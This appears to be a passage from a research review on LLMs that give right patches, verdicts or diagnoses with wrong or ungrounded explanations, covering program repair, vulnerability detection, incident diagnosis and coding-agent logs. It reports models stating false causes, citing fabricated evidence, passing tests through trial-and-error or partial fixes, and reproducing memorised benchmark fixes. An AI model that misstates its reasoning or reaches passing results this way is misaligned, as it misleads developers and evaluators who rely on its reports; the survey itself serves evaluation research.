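The grading rule may partly explain why GPT-5 scored lower on describing its own changes than on explaining the causes of bugs. The researchers compared each explanation with the fixed code in the collection, so an accurate description of a different but valid repair could count as wrong. The figure for causes is probably the better guide to how often GPT-5 misunderstood or misreported a bug.

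The graders agreed on 79.2 per cent of their 648 yes-or-no judgements about correctness, completeness and unnecessary complexity. They would have agreed on about 60 per cent by chance, so kappa was only 0.48. The 72 explanations come from 18 programs, so one confusing bug could account for up to four explanations that name the wrong cause.

The two kinds of score in the table don't cover the same responses. A program counts as repaired if any of the five patches passed its tests, while the grades apply only to the first patch. If the first patch had passed for all 17 programs in the last row, at least five of those patches would have come with a wrong cause. The paper doesn't report first-patch results, so the true number could be lower, and a patch that passes the tests may still be incorrect. The study therefore shows that GPT-5 often misstated the causes of bugs in a set of programs, most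 of which it could repair, but not how often it did so when its patch was correct.

### Earlier studies

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 graded models that are now obsolete, so the error rates they reported are only of historical interest. Their methods still show how much the result depends on what counts as a wrong explanation.

In *Evaluating Explanations for Software Patches Generated by Large Language Models*, Sobania, Geiger and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to explain patches for 30 Defects4J bugs. The patches came from ARJA-e, a repair tool that searches through possible code changes without using a language model. On average, 84 per cent of the explanations were correct and 54 per cent were complete in at least one of three runs. GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it explained the developers' patches for these bugs.

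Counting the best of three runs makes the model look more reliable than a user would find it. A patch counted as correctly explained may have had only one correct explanation out of three, so the share of all explanations that were correct could be anywhere from 28 to 84 per cent. The study also applies to repair systems only by analogy, because describing a given patch is a different task from diagnosing and repairing a bug.

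*A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization* (Kang, An and Yoo, 2023) shows how counting only the best run for each bug raises the measured accuracy of explanations. The paper's system, AutoFL, gives a model one failing test and lets it look up the code that the test runs. The model then explains how the bug arises and names the methods (functions) most likely to be at fault. Kang and colleagues ran AutoFL five times with GPT-3.5 on each of 60 Defects4J bugs and graded the 300 results by hand. Only 20 per cent of the results explained the bug accurately, but 56.7 per cent of the bugs had an accurate explanation in at least one of the five runs.

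Not all of the other 80 per cent of the results were false. AutoFL produced no explanation in 16.3 per cent of the runs. Another 43 per cent were what the researchers called "bland", meaning that they described the test and the code without adding any analysis. A false statement appeared in 26.3 per cent of all results, or about 31 per cent of the explanations that AutoFL produced.

An explanation could also be accurate and still contain a false statement. In one example, AutoFL correctly traced the method calls that led to the failure but suggested the wrong fixes. A single label of "correct" or "incorrect" would not show that one part was right and the other wrong.

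Kang and colleagues also looked at how often the five runs on a bug agreed about the faulty method. When the runs agreed more, the explanations were more likely to be accurate but no less likely to contain a false statement. Where the runs agreed least, 10 per cent of the explanations were accurate and 24.2 per cent contained a false statement. Where they agreed most, the figures were 34.3 and 31.4 per cent.

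For 26 of the 60 bugs, none of GPT-3.5's five explanations was accurate. In 14 of these cases, the tests relied on the project's own helper functions, and the model spent most of its lookups on those instead of the code under test. In six more, the test ran too much code for the model to inspect, and in three the faulty methods were too long for it to read. It consistently reasoned wrongly about only three bugs. Most of the failures therefore arose because the model had not seen enough of the relevant code.

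AutoFL only had to find the bug, so these results say nothing directly about correct patches. The study of students' programs comes closer.

### Limits from feedback on students' programs

*Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 57 short Python programs from introductory exercises, each with one known bug. The models had to explain what was wrong and describe how to fix it, which produced 456 pieces of feedback.

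Two of the researchers graded the feedback on several criteria. An explanation was *accurate* if it identified the known bug and explained it correctly. It was *selective* if it mentioned no nonexistent or irrelevant problems. A fix was accurate if the feedback described the changes the program needed. Both researchers graded 88 pieces of feedback, with a kappa of 0.54, and then divided the rest between them, so most pieces were graded by only one of them.

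GPT-4o explained the bug accurately in 98 per cent of its feedback, but only 44 per cent of the feedback was selective. For Gemma-2B, the smallest model, 44 per cent was accurate and 2 per cent was selective.

Because these grades cover the same responses, they put limits on how often an accurate fix came with a bad explanation. The table gives these limits for five of the models, worked out from the shares that Koutcheme and colleagues report:

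| Model | Accurate fixes, out of 57 | Of these, bug explained wrongly or missed | Of these, nonexistent or irrelevant problem mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 0 to 1 (0–2%) | 28 to 32 (53–60%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50 | 0 to 6 (0–12%) | 34 to 41 (68–82%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 46 | 0 to 9 (0–20%) | 26 to 37 (57–80%) |
| Phi-3-mini | 42 | 1 to 16 (2–38%) | 31 to 42 (74–100%) |
| Gemma-2B | 24 | 0 to 24 (0–100%) | 23 to 24 (96–100%) |

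GPT-4o gave only one inaccurate explanation, but 32 of its explanations were not selective, meaning that they raised extra problems. Its rate of wrong explanations was therefore at most 2 per cent if extra problems are ignored, and more than half if they count as errors. Counting all of them would be too strict, because the researchers noticed that the stronger models often added suggestions about performance, such as replacing a loop with a built-in function. Such advice may be correct even if it is irrelevant to the bug. The weaker models more often added false claims. The selectivity grade combines both kinds of addition, so GPT-4o's rate of false explanations lies somewhere between zero and 60 per cent.

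The fixes in this study are also descriptions of changes, and nobody ran them as patches. A fix could count as accurate even if the feedback also recommended unnecessary changes. The limits therefore apply to accurate repair advice, which is close to but not the same as a correct patch.

ReInFix also uses GPT-4o, and its explanations were wrong 57.1 per cent of the time. On the student programs, GPT-4o failed to explain the known bug in only 2 per cent of cases. Those programs were short exercises with one bug and a clear task, which are much easier to debug than large Java projects. The grading also differed, because an explanation of a student's program counted as accurate if it got the known bug right, whatever else it mentioned. An error rate from one of these settings is a poor predictor of the rate in the other, even with the same model.

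### Whether repair skill is a proxy for explanation quality

Running tests is faster than grading explanations by hand, so it would be convenient if a model's repair score also showed how well it explains bugs. *Benchmarking Educational Program Repair* (Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relative quality of repairs can be "a reliable proxy" for the relative quality of explanations, provided that the model writes the explanation first. The reason given is that a good repair, close to the student's own code, is more likely to follow from a good explanation.

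They argue this but don't test it. Their experiments measured how well five small models repaired students' programs, and nobody graded any explanations.

The later study of feedback on students' programs does test the claim, and its results support it as a way to rank models. The study's eight models rank in almost the same order by accurate fixes as by accurate explanations. The rank correlation is about 0.99, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. This probably overstates the link somewhat, because the same person usually graded both the explanation and the fix in a piece of feedback. Still, a teacher choosing among these models could have picked a good explainer by comparing how often their fixes were accurate.

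However, a ranking doesn't show how often each model is right. Suppose three models correctly repair 90, 60 and 30 of 100 bugs, and correctly explain 50, 30 and 10. The models rank in the same order on both tasks, yet at least 40 of the first model's 90 correct patches have wrong explanations, as do at least 30 of the second's 60 and at least 20 of the third's 30.

A working patch is a reason to trust its explanation only if working patches and correct explanations are strongly linked within a single model's output. Kang and colleagues measured something similar for AutoFL. They gave GPT-3.5 each explanation and the code of the suspected methods, and asked it for several patches. They scored each explanation by the share of the resulting patches that made at least one failing test pass.

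The rank correlation between this score and the accuracy of the explanation was 0.19. The correlation between the score and whether an explanation made false statements and gave no accurate account of the bug was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. A working patch was therefore weak evidence that the explanation was accurate and almost no evidence that it was free of such errors.

The test may have been too crude to reveal a stronger link. GPT-3.5 was weak at repair, and only 55 of the explanations led to a patch that made at least one failing test pass. That is also a lower standard than producing a plausible patch, let alone a correct one. A better repair model might fail mostly when its explanation was wrong, or it might ignore the wrong explanation and repair the bug anyway.

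When the researchers added both error output and mutation results to the prompt, GPT-5 repaired 17 of the quantum programs, up from 14, but correctly explained the cause of the bug in 12, down from 14. The drop of two programs could easily be chance, but the extra information helped GPT-5 find passing patches without improving its explanations of the cause.

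## Right verdicts with wrong reasons in vulnerability detection and incident diagnosis

Studies of program repair rarely grade each patch together with its explanation, but researchers have done similar grading for two related tasks. In vulnerability detection, a model judges whether code contains a security flaw. It usually also describes the flaw, so a right verdict can come with a wrong reason. In incident diagnosis, a model searches a failed service's logs, settings and measurements for the cause of the failure. It has to name the faulty component and often the type of fault.

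Neither task requires a patch, so the results apply to repair only by analogy, but they show how a model can give a right answer with a wrong reason.

### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

The largest count comes from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on code from 114 real vulnerabilities, before and after the developers' fix. One prompt contained only the code and its context, while the other also named a type of flaw and asked whether the code had it. The models gave 4,560 answers, each with a verdict and a stated root cause. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with a reference diagnosis that security researchers had checked.

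The models gave 2,394 right verdicts. GPT-5 judged that the stated cause didn't match the reference in 725 of these (30.3 per cent). The share was 34.6 per cent when the prompt contained no hint and 26.1 per cent when it named a type of flaw.

The paper's abstract attributes all 725 to "hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning", but a stated cause also failed if it left out an essential step or was too generic, so some of the 725 were incomplete rather than false. GPT-5's grading mistakes matter less. People who checked 400 of its grades disagreed with 9 per cent of the mismatches and 1.5 per cent of the matches. If the same error rates apply to the right verdicts, the corrected figure is about 29 per cent.

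The 30.3 per cent also combines right verdicts on flawed code with right verdicts on fixed code. Half of the code samples had already been fixed, and on those an answer could count as a match just because it didn't mention the old flaw. Right verdicts on flawed code probably had the wrong cause more often. Without a hint, the small model Llama 3.1 8B called more than 80 per cent of the flawed samples vulnerable but gave the right cause for fewer than 10 per cent. So at least seven in eight of its right verdicts on flawed code had a cause that didn't match.

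A model can achieve this by calling nearly everything vulnerable. Across all ten models, 52.5 per cent of verdicts were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

In one of the paper's examples, a C function copies text with `strncpy` in a way that can read past the end of the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable. But it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and praised the use of `strncpy` as "good practice", so a programmer who followed its explanation would change the wrong line.

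Lu and colleagues read 400 answers by hand, half matches and half mismatches, and identified 12 types of reasoning failure. Two of the most frequent were misreading the logic inside a function and ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a safety check elsewhere in the code. The models invented variables or function calls less often, so checking only that everything in an explanation exists in the code would miss many of the errors.

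In a separate test on 100 small programs, the researchers renamed variables and inserted code that never runs, leaving the flaws unchanged. They scored the models out of 100 on finding flaws and giving the right cause. These changes lowered the average score without a hint from 53 to 27, so many of the right reasons had depended on how the code looked.

### One wrong chain of reasoning in full

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, illustrate the problem with a C function that removes an entry from a cache, a store of recently used data. These are the lines that matter:

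```c
e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
cache_remove(cache, key);     /* removes entry e */
if (--e->refs == 0) {
    free(e->name);
    free(e);
    audit_log(..., e->name);
}
```

`refs` counts how many parts of the program still use the entry. When it reaches zero, the function frees the entry's name and then the entry itself, which returns their memory to the system. The last call then reads the name from the freed memory. This flaw is called a use after free, and attackers can sometimes exploit it.

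The comment in the second line is out of date. `cache_remove` only takes the entry out of the cache's index and doesn't free it. A model that believes the comment can reason as follows:

| Step | The model's claim | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e` points to an allocated entry | True |
| 2 | `cache_remove` frees `e` | False: it only changes the index |
| 3 | Reading `e->refs` on the next line uses freed memory | False: the entry still exists |
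| 4 | The function has a use-after-free flaw | True, but in the call to `audit_log` |

The verdict and the type of flaw are right, but the explanation is false. A programmer who acted on it would probably read `refs` before calling `cache_remove`. That patch would be wrong because `audit_log` would still read freed memory.

### Checking the chain mechanically

To catch such errors, Hu and colleagues built VERA, an auditing tool that makes the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free prose. The record contains the relevant variables and operations, the changes each operation makes to a variable's state (for example from allocated to freed), the types of flaw present, and a verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record. Most use fixed rules to compare the record with the parsed source code or to check that it is consistent with itself. Two rely mainly on a language model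 because they concern hidden assumptions and different names for the same memory.

On the cache example, VERA finds that the record leaves out both calls to `free` and the final read of the name. It also rejects the claim that `e` changes from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`, because nothing in the code shows that this call frees memory. A judge model that read the same reasoning as ordinary prose also accepted the comment as true and missed the error.

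Hu and colleagues tested the checks by planting errors in records. The checks on execution paths, state changes and the final verdict each caught every planted error of the type they cover. The check on listed variables and operations caught only 53 to 68 per cent, because the researchers had designed it to avoid false alarms. The test doesn't measure how many of the errors the tool flags in ordinary records are real.

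They then used VERA on six models' analyses of C and C++ functions. The table shows how often the records failed five of the checks:

| What the record has to do | Failed, right verdict | Failed, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| List the relevant variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Refer only to execution paths it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| Include every listed operation on the variables it traces | 31% | 31% |
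| Change each variable's state correctly | 39% | 39% |
| Give a verdict that fits its own analysis | 64% | 59% |

Records with right verdicts failed about as often as the others, and slightly more often on three of the checks, so by this measure a right verdict was no evidence of sound reasoning. But the failure rates aren't rates of false explanations, because a record can fail the first and third checks by leaving something out, and a model might understand the code well enough but fill in the form carelessly.

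Lu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, mostly because of how they graded the answers. A model that calls flawed code safe can't name the flaw, so a wrong verdict nearly always comes with a mismatched cause. From their totals, the cause didn't match in about 98 per cent of wrong verdicts, compared with 30 per cent of right ones. VERA is the better test of whether right verdicts come from better reasoning, because it checks individual claims without a reference diagnosis.

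Hu and colleagues also report that judge models reading free-form explanations missed 87 per cent of the flaws that VERA detected. This figure assumes that the flaws VERA reported are real. The judges also read different texts from the ones VERA checked. Each model wrote its free-form explanation separately from its structured record, so some of the flaws may have appeared only in the record. The paper's comparison of the two methods by whole records gives a lower figure, with at most 59 to 78 per cent of the records that VERA faulted passing the judge, depending on the judge model. That is still a high rate of missed errors if most of the flaws VERA reported are real.

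### A hand audit of newer models

Before building VERA, Hu and colleagues had two security experts read free-form explanations from four models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The explanations covered 64 functions with a use-after-free flaw and the fixed version of each.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right verdict for 59 per cent of the functions and wrongly called 38 per cent of the fixed ones vulnerable, so it must have called about 56 per cent of the flawed functions vulnerable. Yet it identified the type of flaw in only 13 per cent of them. In roughly three quarters of its right verdicts on flawed code, it named some other type. Some of these explanations may be true, because types of flaw overlap. For example, a use after free can happen because two parts of a program run in the wrong order, and a model might report the ordering problem instead. Even so, these recent models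 often reached the right verdict without naming the flaw that the developers had fixed.

The paper's detailed results don't support the statement in its abstract that about 60 per cent of right verdicts came with made-up or unverifiable claims. The similar figure in the body is the share of cited outside facts, such as earlier security reports, that were wrong. Only Sonnet 5 cited such facts often, in 44 per cent of its answers, and 61 per cent of those it cited were wrong. For one function, it cited a known vulnerability with a different cause and called both the flawed and the fixed version vulnerable.

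A separate 19 to 34 per cent of answers relied on claims that the experts couldn't check against the code provided. Sonnet 5 said one function was safe because the operating system always calls it with a valid value. That claim might well be true, but it is ungrounded because nothing in the code that Sonnet 5 saw establishes it.

### An earlier study of 300 answers

Researchers had noticed faulty reasoning in vulnerability detection before these audits. In *To Err Is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models that are now obsolete, and none did much better than guessing. Three raters examined 300 answers that called a function vulnerable and found no error in 44 per cent. In half of the 159 answers that discussed a safety check in the code, such as a test for a null pointer, the model misunderstood the check.

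These answers include both right verdicts and false alarms, so we can't use them to calculate an error rate for right verdicts alone. In a follow-up experiment, Steenhoek and colleagues marked the null-pointer checks in the code for the models. Three models then made 15 to 70 per cent fewer errors about the checks, but their verdicts didn't improve significantly. The researchers suggest that later steps in the reasoning still failed.

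### Right diagnoses without the evidence

In incident diagnosis, an agent has to choose what to look at, so researchers can check whether it saw the evidence for its answer. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 754 faults in two demonstration services, an online shop and a train-ticket system, and recorded what standard diagnostic tools showed after each one. An agent could query the recording as if the service were still running, and had to name the faulty component and the type of fault, from 57 possible types.

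For each case, the researchers also listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm the cause, allowing for different ways to find them. Suppose requests never reach a service because the system uses the wrong label to find it. The agent must see that the requests have no destination and compare the label the system uses with the service's actual label.

GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68 per cent of cases on each system. But it hadn't collected all the required evidence for about 49 per cent of its right diagnoses in the shop cases and 43 per cent in the ticket cases. Those diagnoses made up 33.1 per cent of all shop cases and 29.4 per cent of all ticket cases.

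The researchers checked whether their lists were simply too strict. They audited 100 right diagnoses with incomplete evidence from GPT-5 and two other models:

- In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message or event without tracing it to its source.
- In 22, it had guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults.
- In 5, it had established the cause in a valid way that the lists didn't cover.

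In one case, a product catalogue's response times rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported that someone had added an artificial delay to the code. It had read the alerts and error logs but never opened the source file, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

The diagnosis in that case is true but ungrounded. The agents submitted only a component and a fault type, so Wang and colleagues had no written explanations to grade. Their results measure how often agents reached a right diagnosis without enough evidence, not how often those agents would have explained the failure falsely. But an agent that has never seen the faulty line would have to guess at the details if asked for them, and some of those guesses would probably be wrong.

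How much evidence an agent collected also depended on the software around the model. Two set-ups that both used GLM-5.1 diagnosed almost the same share of the ticket failures correctly, 62 and 63 per cent, but one collected all the evidence in 50 per cent of cases and the other in 71 per cent.

### Right diagnoses with an impossible account

Another study of incidents does contain false accounts of how failures happened. For *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave six open models alerts from failures in two demonstration systems, along with a map of how the components were connected. The models had to name the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the failure had spread. The researchers counted a path as valid only if it followed connections that exist in the system.

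They report separate figures for diagnoses and paths, but over the same runs, so the limits derived earlier for patches and explanations also apply here. The table shows the results for each model's first choice on the smaller system. In the runs marked "with tools", the model could query the map and the alerts step by step.

| Model | Right component and fault | Valid path | Right diagnoses with an invalid path |
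|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, with tools | 27% | 1% | At least 96% |
| Qwen 3 32B, with tools | 29% | 11% | At least 62% |
| Qwen 3 32B, single answer | 31% | 15% | At least 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with tools | 27% | 62% | At least 0% |

Most of the right diagnoses from the two Qwen models therefore came with a path that the failure couldn't have taken. Some of these paths may be nearly right, because skipping a single component makes a path invalid. Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model, used its tools to explore the map in only 23 per cent of its runs across the two systems. Llama 3.3 was about as good at diagnosis and much better at paths, so a user could infer little from a right diagnosis about whether the path was possible.

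Riddell and colleagues also list 16 reasoning failures, distinguishing false claims from ungrounded ones. "Fabricated evidence" means citing an alert or log entry that doesn't exist. "Evidential insufficiency" means relying on real evidence that is too weak for the conclusion. A reader can detect fabricated evidence by looking for the cited alert, but detecting insufficient evidence requires thinking of other faults that would have produced the same alerts.

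### What carries over to patches

These rates can't be applied to patches, mainly because the tasks differ in how easily a model can be right by luck. A guessed yes-or-no verdict on an even mix of flawed and fixed code is right half the time. In the study by Riddell and colleagues, a random guess at both the component and the fault would be right 2 per cent of the time on the smaller system and 0.1 per cent on the larger. A patch has to change particular lines in a particular way, so a random edit would almost never work.

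Suppose a model identifies the right cause of 40 per cent of problems and always succeeds on those, but has the wrong cause for the other 60 per cent. If it still gives the right verdict on half of that 60 per cent, 43 per cent of its right verdicts have the wrong cause. If it has to write a patch instead, and a wrong cause leads to a working patch only 5 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of its working patches have the wrong cause.

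A correct patch also rules out some errors that a right verdict allows. The model that blamed `sprintf` could still be right that the function was vulnerable, but a patch to `sprintf` alone would have left the flaw in place. Wrong claims about a bug's location should therefore be rarer among correct patches than among right verdicts, though they do occur, as when GPT-3.5's explanation pointed to a curly bracket. Wrong claims about how a failure spreads, like the impossible paths in the diagnoses, are more likely to accompany correct patches, because a programmer can often repair the right component without knowing how its fault reached the user.

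Repair systems usually have more information, too. They are told that the program has a bug, and they often get a failing test or a bug report. In the study by Lu and colleagues, models gave wrong causes for fewer of their right verdicts when they were given just the name of a type of flaw. A failing test provides much more information about a bug than such a name does.

Other features of repair could push the rate back up. *Cloud-OpsBench* shows that an answer can be hard to guess at random but easy to infer from one clue. Its agents chose among 57 types of fault, yet GPT-5 lacked some of the required evidence for nearly half of its right diagnoses. In repair, an error message about a null pointer could be such a clue, because it suggests adding a routine check.

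Repeated attempts matter as well. Many repair systems run the tests after each patch and try again if any fail. Suppose the model from the calculation above can try up to 20 patches, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing when its explanation is wrong. If the attempts are independent, it will find a passing patch for 64 per cent of the bugs it misunderstands:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 49 per cent of its passing patches would then come with a wrong explanation, which is more than for the yes-or-no verdicts.

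That figure is probably too high for a real system. A model's attempts tend to resemble each other, and a failed test can lead the model to correct its explanation as well as its patch. Some of the passing patches would also be incorrect, so they wouldn't count toward the rate of wrong explanations among correct patches. How much retrying raises that rate depends on whether the system uses a failed test to revise its explanation of the bug or only to choose another edit.

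## How coding agents arrive at patches that pass

A coding agent leaves a log of the files it opened, the edits it made, the tests it ran and the text it wrote. Researchers have used these logs, together with tests of what models remember, to study how agents reach patches that pass. An agent can reach one without correctly diagnosing the bug, by trying edits until one works, remembering the developers' fix, rewriting the code around the bug, or fixing only the symptom.

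The studies of these routes to a passing patch didn't grade the agents' explanations, so they neither measure nor bound how often correct patches come with wrong explanations. They do show when a passing patch is a poor reason to trust the explanation.

### Trial and error

Suppose an agent working on `last_page` guesses that it should replace a zero remainder with some other number. It tries 1, and the test fails. It tries 2, and the test passes because the failing example has a page size of 2. If the agent stops there, its patch overfits. If it happens to try the page size before the constant 2, its patch is correct, but it has learned only that the edit works. It could learn more from the failed attempt by looking at how the output changed.

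In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing runs show signs of a weak process like this one. They studied runs by eight models on SWE-bench Verified, all using OpenHands, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands. They had enough passing runs to compare with each other on 47 tasks, for a total of 1,136 passing runs.

Sahoo and colleagues' scoring program labels each step of a run as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. It merges other passing runs of the same task into a map of known routes to a solution, then compares the run with that map. A run scores higher if it covers more of a known route, and if it moves from exploring to editing to checking without backtracking or repeating failed actions. Passing is worth 10 of the 100 points. They call a passing run with fewer than 47 points a "Lucky Pass".

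By this measure, 122 of the passing runs (10.7 per cent) were lucky. The share ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for GPT-4.1, and it was 18.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, even though that model solved 77.3 per cent of its attempts. These figures depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. The researchers took it from a different score, for which it was the value that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot.

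They sorted the lucky runs into five kinds. The last column of this table is an inference from the agents' behaviour:

| What the agent did | Runs | What it suggests about the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated similar edits until one worked | 42 | The agent may have found the edit before it knew why it works |
| Made a partial fix that weak tests let through | 41 | The explanation may cover only part of the cause |
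| Made a short fix and didn't check it | 19 | No test result supports it, though it may be right |
| Solved the task in an unusual but valid way | 15 | No particular reason for doubt |
| Explored at length without focus | 5 | Little either way |

The paper calls all 122 patches correct, but they had only passed the tests, and the 41 partial fixes are probably incorrect. Without the 15 unusual but valid solutions, 9.4 per cent of passing runs have a weak process.

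Scoring doesn't test whether an agent's stated cause is true, so an agent can score high without understanding the bug. For example, an agent could read the source code of `find`, wrongly blame `get_relative_timestamp` for moving the pointer, make one edit and run the tests, and the run would still look orderly. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* found at least one false claim in nearly every successful run it examined, so orderly runs probably contain false claims too.

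The more successful agents tend to read before they edit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78), and agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more (0.68).

Checking the patch mattered less consistently. One agent, combining the Trae software with the Doubao model, solved 78 per cent of the tasks but used only 0.1 per cent of its steps for validation. It may have diagnosed the bugs by reading the code or seen some of the fixes before.

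### Remembered fixes

A model trained on the developers' fix can reproduce it without diagnosing the bug. OpenAI found GPT-5.2's recall of the fix to Django's login code in a wider test. It gave GPT-5 the developer patch for each SWE-bench Verified task and had it question three models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three had memorized some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the lines beneath it that the developers had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username check, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's identifier.

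These prompts asked the models to remember, so the results show what they can recall, not what they do in ordinary repair. OpenAI also gives an example from an ordinary run, in discussing 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although they seemed almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter may have been new in Django 4.1 or 4.2.

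In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for memorisation across the whole benchmark. They gave ten models only the text of each issue and the name of the project, and asked which file needed to change. The models named the right file in 60 to 76 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53 per cent of tasks from seven other popular Python projects. The gap remained when the researchers excluded issues that mention the file.

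A model could also work out the file from general knowledge of how the project is organised. That knowledge is less able to explain the results of another test, in which Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked the models to write them again. For Claude 4 Opus, 34.9 per cent of five-token sequences (tokens are short pieces of text) matched the developers' version on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2 per cent on mostly newer issues from the same projects. General familiarity with the projects should have helped about equally with both.

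In a third test, the models saw only the code just before a change and reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7 to 31.6 per cent of tasks. This is weaker evidence, because some fixes are short and predictable, and the researchers didn't run this test on another benchmark for comparison. An exact match is good evidence of memorisation only if a model that hadn't memorised the fix would be unlikely to produce it. *Demystifying Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair via a General Hypothesis Testing Framework* (Kong, Xie and Liu, 2025) argues that some earlier tests may not meet this condition.

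Memorisation also varies between models. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) reports strong signs of it on Defects4J for an older model, codegen-multi, but only limited signs for Llama 3.1.

A memorized fix can come with an accurate explanation. Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced a correct description of the username bug, in which the old check accepted names ending in a line break. Developers publish their reasons alongside their patches, so a model that has memorized a fix may well have memorized the reason for it. A false explanation is more likely when the model has memorized only the patch and has to generate a reason.

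Memorization could therefore make a model's explanations more accurate for well-known bugs than for bugs in private code. ThinkRepair and ReInFix showed little sign of this, but they used older models.

### Rewriting the code

A model can also remove a bug by replacing the code around it. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026) planted one to four single-line bugs in each of several thousand short programs and told nine models to fix the programs with as few changes as possible.

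The researchers had planted the bugs, so they knew which lines needed to change and could calculate a repair's *precision*, the share of changed lines that the repair needed. If a program has two faulty lines and the model changes those two and eight others unnecessarily, the precision is 20 per cent. The scoring allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix needs them.

Zhu and colleagues also checked each bug separately. They took the model's edits for that bug, used the original code to fix the others, and ran the tests. The table shows average results for four models with similar pass rates:

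| Model | Programs that passed | Precision | Bugs fixed when checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |

GPT-5.1-Codex changed many more lines than it needed to, and its precision was far below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Failed repairs also lower precision, but they can't explain this gap because the two models passed about as often.

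The last column is lower than the first for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex, though it should be at least as high if every bug in a passing program counts as fixed. In at least 8 per cent of DeepSeek's programs and 4 per cent of GPT-5.1-Codex's, the program passed even though the edits matched to one of its bugs didn't fix that bug on their own. The model had probably rewritten so much that no separate part of the patch corresponded to that bug.

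A patch that rewrites many lines gives little evidence of where the bug was. If a model rewrites forty lines and blames one of them, the patch is consistent with that claim whichever line the model blames. A small patch at least shows which lines the model identified as needing changes. But Zhu and colleagues didn't ask for explanations, and a model might correctly identify the faulty line and still rewrite the rest.

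In a further test on 500 of the programs, the models could revise failed repairs up to three times. In one setting they saw only their earlier attempts, and in the other they also saw the tests and error messages. More programs passed in both settings, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. So the models seem to have used failures more as a prompt to keep rewriting than as evidence about where the bug was.

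Models probably rewrite less in other settings. These programs are short enough to replace entirely. An agent can't replace a whole project of several hundred files, although it can still rewrite a function. The researchers also removed 1,840 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly, which lowers the average precision.

### Treating the symptom

An agent can find the file that contains a bug and still misjudge what is wrong there. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, even though each developer patch changes no more than ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. They attributed the failure in 10 of the 12 tasks to a fix at the wrong level of the program or with the wrong scope. In the other two, the agent abandoned a correct fix or used the wrong typesetting commands.

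One of the 10, matplotlib-23476, concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, such as those of M1 Macs, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution and stores the original value separately. When a user saves the figure to a file, Matplotlib saves the doubled value. It doubles that value again when the user reloads the figure, so the resolution goes from 200 to 400 to 800 dots per inch. The developers' three-line fix restores the original value before saving.

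The best agent found the file with the saving code and understood that the resolution was doubling. It then tried to stop the doubling by editing four other files, which handle the display. But Matplotlib is supposed to double the resolution on these screens. The doubling is a cause of the failure but not the defect, much like the minus sign the user types in the `find` bug. An explanation that blamed the display code would describe most of the mechanism correctly but get the defect's location wrong.

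Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests. Passing these tests is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because an agent that misunderstands a bug is likely to write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The patches failed the benchmark's hidden tests because those tests check behaviour at the level of the root cause.

Some of the rejected patches would have passed weaker tests, and any explanation that mistook the symptom for the cause would have been accepted with them. Sahoo and colleagues found 41 partial fixes, about 3.6 per cent of all passing runs, which suggests that this happens even on SWE-bench Verified.

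Such cases raise the rate of wrong explanations among plausible patches but not among correct ones. An evaluator who relies on tests alone can't separate the two rates, and a newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve this. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because their tests are weak.

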